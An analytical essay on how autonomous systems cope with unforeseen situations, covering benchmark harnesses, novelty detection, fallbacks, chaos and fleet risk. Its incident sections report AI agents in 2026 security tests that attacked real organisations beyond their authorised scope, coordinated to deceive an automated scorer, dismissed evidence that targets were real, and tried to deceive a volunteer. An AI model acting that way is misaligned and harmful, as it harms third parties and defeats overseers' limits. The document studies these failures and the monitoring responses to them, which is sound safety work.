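The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In July, OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning, and summarising instead of dropping messages, raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

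TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra scored 54.9 points higher than Sol on the Standard harness, and changing the harness added another 37.2.

Memory also mattered more than the amount of reasoning. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize found that Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, which let the model remember its earlier work, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, so extra reasoning made little difference. This complicates the claim that adaptation grows with reasoning.

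ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the fair comparison between companies, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. The higher figure seems more informative about whether a system can cope with an unfamiliar world, because the adapter contained no hints about the games and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But the gap between the two figures suggests that a developer who trims a system's memory to save money may lose much of the system's ability to adapt.

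At its maximum setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after these began to finish the games. In a separate test with a code interpreter, Astra wrote programs to handle navigation, combat and moving patrols in a maze with guards, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. That last program does the job Langley gave to a monitoring component, and no human designer specified it for that game.

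### Are the test worlds too easy?

ARC Prize itself warns that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* repeats the point among its reasons for doubting OpenAI's claims about Astra. The games also wait while the model thinks, but cross traffic keeps moving. Every game has a solution that at least two people have found. A player who loses a life loses only some actions, and some games have an undo key.

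The more important difference for this question is that a player of ARC-AGI-3 starts without a plan and can tell at once that it is somewhere new, whereas the car in Austin had a plan and apparently took the junction for an ordinary one. Later levels add mechanics, which tests whether a player can revise its ideas, but the score does not show how far performance falls when a familiar task changes without warning. The score is therefore good evidence of how well a system learns an unfamiliar world, but weaker evidence of how well it notices changes in a familiar one.

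Another worry is that models may have practised on material similar to the tests. ARC Prize believes that companies' models had, by accident or design, trained on a great deal of material resembling ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour codes correctly though the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the tests. ARC Prize's September analysis does not establish whether Astra had practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Such practice would not discredit the result, since this view recommends training on generated games, but it would limit what can be concluded from it. A company can easily generate millions of grid games, but it cannot simulate streets or hospitals nearly as faithfully.

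Supporters can reply that any test covers less than the real world does, and that these games exclude nearly everything a model learns from text, which helps it elsewhere. They can also point to larger games, such as *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, in which the model beat a randomised challenge in that game. Developers can add time pressure, unannounced changes and permanent losses to generated worlds. They have also begun to train software agents on altered environments and to test robots in unfamiliar homes. A system that needs fewer actions to learn also has fewer chances to do damage while learning.

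This last argument is only partly convincing, because one action can be enough. The reply also needs evidence that a system which adapts well will keep to its limits when a task has no permitted solution. OpenAI built a test of this after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, and that Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one test that OpenAI designed. Later in September OpenAI shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

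## The view that surprises can be contained by engineering

Many machines that people trust with their lives cannot adapt to anything. A fuse cuts the current without diagnosing the fault, and a lift's brakes grip the rails when it falls too fast, whatever the reason. Supporters of the engineering view think developers can make autonomous systems safe in much the same way. They say the system has to recognise when it reaches the limits of its competence and have a harmless action available, and people can handle the rest.

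The best argument for this view is that there are far fewer responses than surprises. Nobody can list everything that might block a taxi's lane, but the taxi can only slow down, go round, pull over, stop or ask for help. Stopping may be the right response to a mattress, a sinkhole and a street parade, so the taxi can respond correctly without knowing which one it has met. This also answers part of the Knightian objection, because a developer can choose a response to events nobody has listed without knowing what they might be.

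Developers protect against surprises in layers. They limit the conditions in which the system operates, add an alarm for unfamiliar situations, choose a fallback and put a person on call. After a failure, they repair the fault in every copy of the system.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broad version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think discussions of control focus too much on the extremes of trusting the model's own judgement and having a person approve every action. If a person must approve everything, they argue, that person usually ends up approving actions without scrutiny, or the product loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods from older branches of engineering, such as circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a safety threshold, and monitoring that brings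 in a person only when needed.

Certification researchers hold a more cautious version of this view. Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin leads a project on dynamic certification, which Levy describes in *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2026). A regulator or developer would first approve a system for limited uses, then widen them as evidence accumulated, much as doctors test a drug in stages. The researchers want to keep estimating a system's risk and keep that risk within bounds, rather than declare the system absolutely safe.

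### Restricting the operating domain

A driverless taxi company can keep its cars to certain streets, hours and weather. Engineers can similarly limit a software agent by giving it access only to what its task requires, a practice known in security as least privilege. An agent without the password to a payroll database cannot corrupt the database, even if it misunderstands its task.

The great strength of a restriction is that it limits the damage from surprises that nobody detects. But it has to hold, and the restrictions on OpenAI's agents did not hold when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

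A restriction also cannot keep surprises out of the permitted area. Waymo recorded the Austin crash as inside its car's operating domain. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a driverless car might have to stop, in three groups: failures within the domain, reaching the domain's limits, and causes the designers did not consider. The third group includes events "beyond imagination", which engineers cannot test for.

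A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough, and one standard definition requires the argument to hold "in a given operating environment". In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, points out that real environments change and that nobody has defined them completely. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) starts from the same problem and proposes repeated approval. This is a sensible response to slow changes, but it cannot help with a surprise that arrives between two reviews.

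### Raising an alarm at the unfamiliar

An ordinary classifier puts anything unfamiliar into a category it already has, as with the medical images of a new disease. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, discusses this "open category problem" in Creighton's *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (2018). His group's example is a program that counts freshwater insects and classifies new species as ones it was trained on.

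A common remedy is an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual each object looks and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Some familiar objects look odd and some unfamiliar ones look ordinary, so a low threshold causes many false alarms and a high one misses many unfamiliar objects. Developers can measure false alarms on objects they have already labelled, but misses are harder to measure because nobody has a labelled collection of unknown objects.

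Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues found a way round this in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018). Their method uses one collection that contains only known objects and a second, unlabelled collection from the field, such as recordings from cars on highways, that includes some aliens. The developer must also know the share, *a*, of objects in the second collection that are alien, or use an overestimate of it.

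For any threshold, let F be the share of objects that score below it. The unlabelled collection is a mixture, so:

F_mix = (1 − a)F_known + aF_alien

Rearranging gives the quantity that nobody can measure directly:

F_alien = (F_mix − (1 − a)F_known) / a

This is the share of aliens the alarm misses. Suppose that 2% of the unlabelled objects are alien. At a certain threshold, 95% of the known objects and 93.12% of the unlabelled ones score below it. Then:

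F_alien = (0.9312 − 0.98 × 0.95) / 0.02 = 0.0002 / 0.02 = 0.01

The alarm misses 1% of aliens and goes off for 5% of known objects. If 200 of 10,000 objects from the field were aliens, it would catch 198 of them and raise 490 false alarms, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

This result required no labeled aliens. Given enough data, the method can meet its target for misses even with a poor anomaly detector, though it will then raise more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues aimed to catch 95% of aliens in six standard datasets, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

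The method's weakness is that dividing by a magnifies errors in F_mix. If the measured F_mix is wrong by 0.001, the estimated miss rate moves by 0.001/0.02, or 5 percentage points. A reading of 0.9322 would put the miss rate at 6%, and 0.9302 would put it at −4%, which is impossible. In a random sample of 10,000 objects, chance alone typically shifts F_mix by about 0.0025, which moves the estimated miss rate by nearly 13 points.

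The amount of data needed for a guarantee therefore grows roughly with 1/a². Suppose a developer aims to catch 99% of aliens and wants to be 95% confident of catching at least 95%. With aliens at 2%, the 2018 theorem requires about 13 million objects in each collection, and with aliens at 0.2% it requires about 1.4 billion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem overstates the need, but small samples still fell short in their tests on artificial data. With 1% aliens and a target of 98%, the alarm caught 71% of aliens when each collection held 100 objects and 93% when each held 10,000.

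Overestimating a is safe with respect to misses, but it can cause many more false alarms. Overstating it by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points. In a follow-up, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues compared nine ways to estimate a from the data and found that several worked well enough to use.

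Like Good and Turing's method, this one assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones. A guarantee based on recordings made before electric scooters reached a city therefore does not cover scooters. Liu and colleagues also say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose what to send. The method turns the part of the unknown it can sample into ordinary risk, but the rest remains Knightian uncertainty.

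### When detection is impossible to learn

Other researchers have asked when a detector could learn to spot aliens from known objects alone. Roughly, detection is learnable if some method's error rate approaches the best possible as it sees more examples, whatever the aliens turn out to be. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no method can do this in general. In some settings it is impossible even if no alien is identical to any known object. They conclude that developers should not expect a detector that works everywhere, but they identify cases where detection is learnable, such as when alien images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style.

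Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They show that a detector can learn to spot alien objects if there is a minimum gap between them and known ones. Suppose a detector measures only height, and a developer knows that every alien differs from every known object by more than 5 cm. If a known object is 150 cm tall, anything between 145 and 155 cm must be familiar. The detector accepts anything within 5 cm of an example it has seen and raises an alarm at everything else. It never misses an alien, and it raises fewer false alarms as it sees more examples. Without a minimum gap, an alien could be 150.001 cm tall, and no finite number of examples would establish which heights are familiar. Detection can also be learnable when probabilities vary smoothly, provided the two groups do not overlap.

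Someone still has to know that the gap exists. A passer-by in a reflective jacket who waves at traffic may look almost the same on camera as a traffic officer.

Many detectors in common use start from a classifier and check either whether its confidence is low or whether its internal description of the object is far from those of the training examples. According to Li, Lu and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), neither check measures unfamiliarity. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories, so one trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence because the aeroplane has some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

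Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its internal features could reveal that a dog was new. The detector gave a dog a higher anomaly score than a familiar object about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. Choosing the most informative features raised detection by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one set of new categories were worse for others, and a developer does not know beforehand which ones will appear. A detector that performs close to chance could still meet a target for misses under the 2018 method, but only by flagging nearly everything.

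Probably none of these alarms would have helped in Austin, where each object was likely familiar and an alarm would have had to judge the sequence of events. In 2018 Dietterich planned to work toward such an alarm, with a system that would predict the results of its actions and call for help if they led to a state it rated as alien. This could catch more problems, but the predictions would come from a learned model with its own blind spots.

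### Stopping is not always safe

Regulators of driverless cars call the fallback a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the stopped state it ends in a minimal risk condition. Dietterich's general reason for stopping is that "removing energy from the system is a good idea." But he notes that if the unfamiliar object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, a car that brakes hard may skid or be hit from behind.

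Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that stopping as a fallback tacitly assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. They collected public reports of cases where this was false. In 2026 a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance until first responders steered it out of the way. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In the second case, the fallback itself caused a correlated failure. These reports show that stopping can do harm, but not how often, because nobody reports stops that go well.

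As Kröger and Brettin stress, a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time, so it may still be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre. This is a problem for the engineering view, because the fallback then needs some of the understanding it was meant to replace. Finding an empty kerb is still much easier than interpreting a parade, but a car that misreads the street may also be wrong about whether the kerb is empty.

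Halting can also cause harm in software. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records from one database to another can leave both unusable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing systems so that people can reverse an agent's actions, which would make halting much safer. Developers can do this for database records, but not for an email already sent or a car already in the path of an ambulance.

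### Calling a person

A car that has stopped usually needs someone to get it moving again. EU rules allow it to leave the minimal risk condition once its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that whatever made it stop is no longer present, but an ISO standard from 2024 always requires human involvement. In Germany, the operator reviews manoeuvres that the car proposes and may have to suggest an alternative. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for the rest of the process, such as what to do with a car that has lost its backup power supply but can still drive.

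They also doubt that operators will perform well. After hours with little to do, an operator may suddenly have to work out a stranded car's situation from incomplete data and judge whether it can safely rejoin traffic. They think errors are fairly likely, but expect experience to reduce them. They think technology could eventually take over much of the work, but that such cars will need outside help at least while they are being introduced.

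Even excellent operators can handle only a limited number of requests. Consider a hypothetical company with 1,000 cars and 70 operators. If each operator needs 2 minutes to clear a request, together they can clear 2,100 an hour. On a normal day, each car might ask for help once an hour, so the operators would be busy less than half the time. But if something affects the whole city and every car asks for help every 5 minutes, the operators will receive 12,000 requests an hour, nearly six times what they can handle.

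If each car waits for an answer and then drives for 5 minutes before asking again, the queue eventually stabilises, but with more than 800 of the 1,000 cars stationary at any moment, some of them in traffic lanes. The operators clear 35 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 29 minutes. It drives for 5 of those minutes and stands still for the other 24.

The staffing looked generous on the assumption that cars would run into trouble independently. But a shared cause, such as San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, can affect many cars at once. The company would then need 400 operators to keep up, which would remove much of the financial reason for driverless cars. It could instead send cars to park at the first sign of a citywide problem, but that requires an early warning. Or it could authorise them to handle the problem without asking, but it would need to have foreseen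 the problem.

False alarms also take up the operators' time. Suppose each car judges only 200 objects an hour, far fewer than a city street contains. With the alarm in the earlier example, each car would raise about ten false alarms an hour, while the operators could answer only about two requests per car. Raising the threshold would reduce the calls, but the car would miss more aliens. The car therefore has to resolve most alarms itself, and the better it does this, the less the design depends on containment alone.

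### Repairing the whole fleet

Human drivers mostly do not learn from one another's mistakes, but a company can install a repair in every car it runs, so a fleet should become safer with each failure its engineers understand. Shared software makes this possible, though it also makes correlated failure possible. Dynamic certification would add a decision about where the cars may operate before and after the repair. Its supporters do not claim to have worked out how to do this. Fridovich-Keil, a member of the Texas team, said that "dynamic certification is hard" and that "there's a reason it's not solved yet" in The Daily Texan's *Engineering researchers explore new safety systems for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

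Engineers make these repairs after at least one failure, and Waymo needed months to fix its cars after the Austin crash. The method works well if the first failures are small and engineers can find their cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be the usual pattern, because organisations will not trust a system with important tasks until it has proved reliable in less critical ones. They point out that Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, outlasted more aggressive rivals such as Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. They believe safety was part of the reason, though a handful of companies is a small sample.

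They also describe how their optimism might prove wrong. Competition could push companies to deploy systems without adequate control, or a single agent could run almost every consumer device and destroy data on a catastrophic scale before anyone repaired the agent. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Good behaviour in minor work is also weak evidence of how a system will handle a situation that has not yet occurred, so a system could deserve its promotion and still meet its first serious surprise in a job where even one failure would be unacceptable.

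## The argument that real-world chaos makes the problem urgent

The argument for urgency is that companies may not get the time that Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to have for learning from small failures. It has five premises:

1. The world keeps producing situations that nobody listed in advance.
2. Better prediction cannot remove them.
3. Autonomous systems meet more of them as companies deploy more systems.
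4. Copies of one system fail together.
5. Repairs come after the harm.

If all five are true, unforeseen situations will cause increasing harm as deployment grows, until systems learn to cope with them or companies limit deployment.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction, because its premises come from people with different aims, some of whom would reject the conclusion. Lehman and colleagues hold that the world keeps producing situations that no one has listed, and Koopman says much the same about the environments in which safety cases have to hold. The claim about prediction comes from *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Heninger and Johnson argue that even an arbitrarily intelligent AI would have limits, which is fairly reassuring.

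The claim about deployment is close to a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI said that misbehaviour it had seen in tests could become more common as models become more capable and accessible. The claim about copies generalises from cases such as the robotaxis that stopped together in North Beach. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that repairs mostly come after failures.

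### How quickly predictions fail

In ordinary speech, chaos means disorder. In mathematics, a chaotic system may follow simple and fixed rules, but any small uncertainty about its present state grows exponentially. If the initial error is d and it grows by a factor k at each step, then:

error after n steps = d × kⁿ

Suppose a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches some size D. Setting d × kⁿ equal to D and taking logarithms gives the number of steps for which prediction works:

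n = ln(D/d) / ln(k)

Heninger's worked example, published by AI Impacts, is a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

The growth factor comes from the geometry of one bounce. Let b be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of the disk, and θ the angle at which the ball meets the surface, so that b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path changes the angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball leaves at the same angle it arrived at, so its direction is wrong by 2dθ. After it crosses the gap, it is off course by 2L dθ, which is at least (2L/R) × db. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

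If the player could launch the ball with an error no larger than an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, the error would grow to the radius of a disk after ln(0.02/10⁻¹⁰)/ln(5) ≈ 11.9 bounces. The player then couldn't tell whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a much better launch, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. So no intelligence could predict this game 12 bounces ahead.

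Better measurement helps surprisingly little. Each row of this table has a launch error a thousand times smaller than the row above:

| Launch error | Bounces before prediction fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 mm | 7.6 |
| 0.0000001 mm (an atom) | 11.9 |

A thousandfold improvement always adds about 4.3 bounces (ln(1,000)/ln(5)). Weather forecasting has a similar limit. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about 10 days, when historical averages for the same place give a better forecast.

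### Steering without long predictions

Heninger concludes from the pinball game that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy for a system they cannot predict. Critics reply that controlling a system is different from predicting it. Someone balancing a broom on one hand does not know which way it will lean a minute from now, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving the hand. Fusion researchers similarly hold an unstable plasma in place with fast but fairly simple controls.

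The pinball example shows why this works. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball back on course after every bounce, to within 0.1 mm. If the error grew fivefold with each bounce, the ball would be at most about 0.5 mm off at the next disk, and the machine would then correct it again. This could continue indefinitely, although the machine never looked more than one bounce ahead. If it corrected the ball only after every third bounce, the error would reach 12.5 mm, still less than the radius of a disk. After a fourth bounce it would reach 62.5 mm, and the ball would probably be lost. The system therefore doesn't need long predictions, but it needs to make each correction before its predictions fail.

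AI Impacts concedes part of this. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the board by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up ramps where they know what it will do. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts also accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions every day.

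A second reply is that if chaos made good planning impossible, it would do so for people too. People cannot predict the pinball for 12 bounces or the weather for a month, yet they fly aircraft and run hospitals. Chaos therefore cannot explain why AI systems cope with surprises less well than people do.

Because the real world is chaotic, a developer cannot test a system in advance on the exact events it will meet next month, however good the simulator. The system has to respond to events as they happen, and quickly enough that its errors can still be corrected. A driverless car can adjust its steering many times a second, but an agent that makes a payment may get no chance to correct it.

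But chaos does not by itself produce new kinds of situation. After 20 bounces nobody knows which disk the ball will hit next, but there are still only three disks. A developer could simulate many games to estimate how often the ball hits each one, so this is ordinary risk. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable. The statistics of more complicated ones can also change unpredictably, which is closer to Knightian uncertainty.

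People invent new vehicles and new laws, and they also react to one another's plans. AI Impacts suggests that this may make markets hard to predict, since traders look for patterns and act on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear. The belief that prediction cannot eliminate unlisted situations therefore rests mostly on Lehman and colleagues' argument about the unknown, and the mathematics of chaos adds little to it.

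### More trips and more surprises

The more trips a fleet makes, the more often it will encounter rare situations. If a robotaxi fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, a situation that arises once in a million trips will occur every two weeks on average. Someone who makes 1,000 car trips a year would encounter it about once in 1,000 years. A company with a large fleet therefore has to plan for events that an individual driver can reasonably ignore.

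This does not make any single trip more dangerous. Human drivers making 500,000 trips a week between them would meet the situation just as often, but they would not all respond in the same way. If one driver in twenty misread it, there would be one or two mistakes a year. If the fleet's software misreads it every time, there will be 26, and if the software always handles it correctly, there will be none.

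Slow repairs make the total worse. If p is the chance of the situation on each trip, N the number of trips a week and T the number of weeks between the first failure and the end of the repair, then:

expected encounters before the repair is complete = p × N × T

Waymo took 26 weeks to finish its repair for hand signals. In that time, a one-in-a-million situation would occur 13 times (0.000001 × 500,000 × 26), or 130 times in a fleet ten times larger. To keep that number from growing, a company has to halve its repair time whenever it doubles its fleet.

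These are averages. The 26 encounters a year might come in different weeks, leaving engineers time to act after the first, or a blackout could cause all 26 in one afternoon.

### The software-agent incidents of 2026

The argument assumes that systems fail because the world surprises them. This can be checked against real failures described in three disclosures from the summer of 2026. All three concern cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice system to show what it can do, and in each case agents went on to act against real organisations or people.

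#### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces these incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but people had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The models then mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

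The environment did not change during these runs. The models' developer had told them that every system they could reach was a simulation, which was false from the start. Their initial mistake was therefore fairly understandable, but they differed in what they did when evidence of it appeared.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. It recognised in all four that the company's system was real, and continued. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
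- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself back into believing in the simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Its actions affected 15 outside systems.
- An unreleased research model eventually worked out that its target was real and stopped by itself.

Opus 4.7 therefore detected the problem but did not stay within its limits, while Mythos 5 explained away correct evidence. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's aims match what its developers intend. It also saw some sign that newer models behave better, but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

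#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face was mainly a case of agents pursuing a goal past its limits. OpenAI had set them a difficult security test with 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved before the incident. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they spent more effort on a task.

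METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it, since they already had a way to produce the answers.

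The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One of them hesitated to harm a real company, then dropped its doubts when another agent told it to go ahead. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores. But their mistake about the scoring does not excuse the attack, because they still knew it was out of bounds.

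People also contributed. Some tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products. An OpenAI team had noticed early signs of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not realise how important those signs were. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions the company gave the agents, so outsiders could not judge from the report how clearly OpenAI had stated the limits.

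METR's account has its own weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their central findings agree with OpenAI's account, but they did not check OpenAI's other claims.

#### The AI Security Institute's runs

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and, in ten of them, found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer who maintained a public software project, and the volunteer refused its request.

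Here too, the agents pursued a goal past its limits. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what AISI found "genie behavior", presumably after genies who grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

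Misconfiguration explains part of the result, because in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in others the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still did something it wasn't permitted to do. AISI could not say for certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, so it is unclear how much they misread the situation.

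### Shared behaviour and late repairs

The agents in these cases met ordinary websites, companies and people, and in no case did real-world chaos surprise a system that was otherwise working as intended. The unexpected element was largely the agents' own behavior, which their developers had not foreseen. The incidents are therefore weak evidence for the premise that the world keeps producing unlisted situations, but they bear on the claims about copies and repairs.

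Copies of one model behaved less uniformly than the argument assumes. A language model's choices vary between runs, so its copies do not always fail together. Opus 4.7 made the same bad decision in all four runs, but Mythos 5 went out of bounds in only nine of its 43 runs at AISI. In OpenAI's test, which involved tens of thousands of agents across several models, some agents that found the others' messages refused to take part.

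Communication can make up for this. At OpenAI, the agents divided up the work, influenced one another's judgement and shared discoveries, so hundreds could use what one had found. AISI saw this on a smaller scale, when later agents found and used what an earlier one had left for them. Correlated failure may therefore spread through communication between agents as well as come from a shared flaw. A developer who tests one agent alone would miss failures that spread this way.

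The evidence that repairs come late is much stronger. AISI noticed the behaviour within three days of it starting, through general security monitoring. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible about a week after the attack. Anthropic found its first three incidents up to three months after they happened, and two of the organisations had not noticed anything themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only after realising in August that its earlier search had missed some records.

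All three organisations changed their methods afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such measures could reduce T from months to minutes for failures that the monitors recognise. They help less with kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet set a monitor to detect.

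### How widely agents are deployed

Developers already run agents in very large numbers. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, including security tests, training environments and the logs of agents that other agents had started. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, which suggests the scale an AI product can reach.

These figures are a poor measure of exposure to surprises. Most of Anthropic's transcripts come from closed environments where an agent can do little damage, and a request for a line of code is not an autonomous action. A better measure would be the number of agents that act without approval on real systems, along with what they have permission to change. An agent that can move money adds a good deal more danger than one that drafts replies for a person to check, which adds almost none.

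The chance of failure per run, p, is even less certain. In AISI's tests, agents went out of bounds in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. In Anthropic's first review, the figure was six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, but the two organisations counted different things. AISI also gave every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model might have found a way online. Because p depends so much on the setting, multiplying the rate from one test by the number of agents in use does not give a trustworthy forecast.

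### The case that the urgency is overstated

The reports on these incidents also contain most of the case against urgency. The agents were in tests that asked them to attack something, with their usual safeguards switched off. AISI found no real-world harm from its runs and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did. OpenAI built a test after the attack and found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

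Anthropic's larger search supports the same conclusion. It found the four known incidents among the 481 million transcripts and no others of similar or greater severity. On this evidence, serious misbehaviour is rare, developers can detect it, and known methods would stop most of it. Supporters of the engineering view could add that the remedy was a familiar kind of containment, which the developers had failed to apply to their own tests. As deployment grows, developers also have more revenue to pay for monitoring and more small failures to learn from.

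This is a good reason not to treat the incidents as typical of agents in ordinary use, but a less convincing reason to relax. OpenAI's hundredfold figure comes from a test modelled on an earlier attack, so it shows that the company could prevent a repeat of that attack, but not that it would stop an unfamiliar failure. The companies reporting that their safeguards work also sell the products those safeguards protect. OpenAI also expects many other models to reach comparable abilities soon, including open-source ones, which anyone can run without the safeguards.

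Some of the people closest to the events were alarmed. One investigator of the OpenAI attack called it "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". AISI was more cautious about generalizing from its results, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

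The incidents make a stronger case for urgent work on monitoring and limiting agents' permissions than for urgency about novelty in general. Developers discovered the failures late, at a time when there are many agents and their failure rate is poorly known. The incidents do not show that an unpredictable world is overwhelming systems that otherwise work well. The danger depends on what the agents control. Forlini notes that a similar attack on a bank or a hospital could have had more serious consequences than the one on Hugging Face. In such places, the first failure of some kind could do irreversible damage before developers can fix the cause, however quickly they respond.

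## Do software agents adapt when an assumption fails?

The agents in the 2026 incidents mostly encountered systems that nobody had altered, so those cases give little evidence of how an agent responds when its surroundings change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) tests this by deliberately changing the surroundings of terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer.

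### Breaking one assumption

Their program, AGNI (short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), starts from a task that an agent can already do. Each task consists of an instruction, an environment (the files, tools and settings of a practice computer) and a grader, which is a script that checks the result. AGNI alters only the environment, in five steps:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
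2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as which files exist, which tools work, what the agent has permission to do and how the computer responds to a command.
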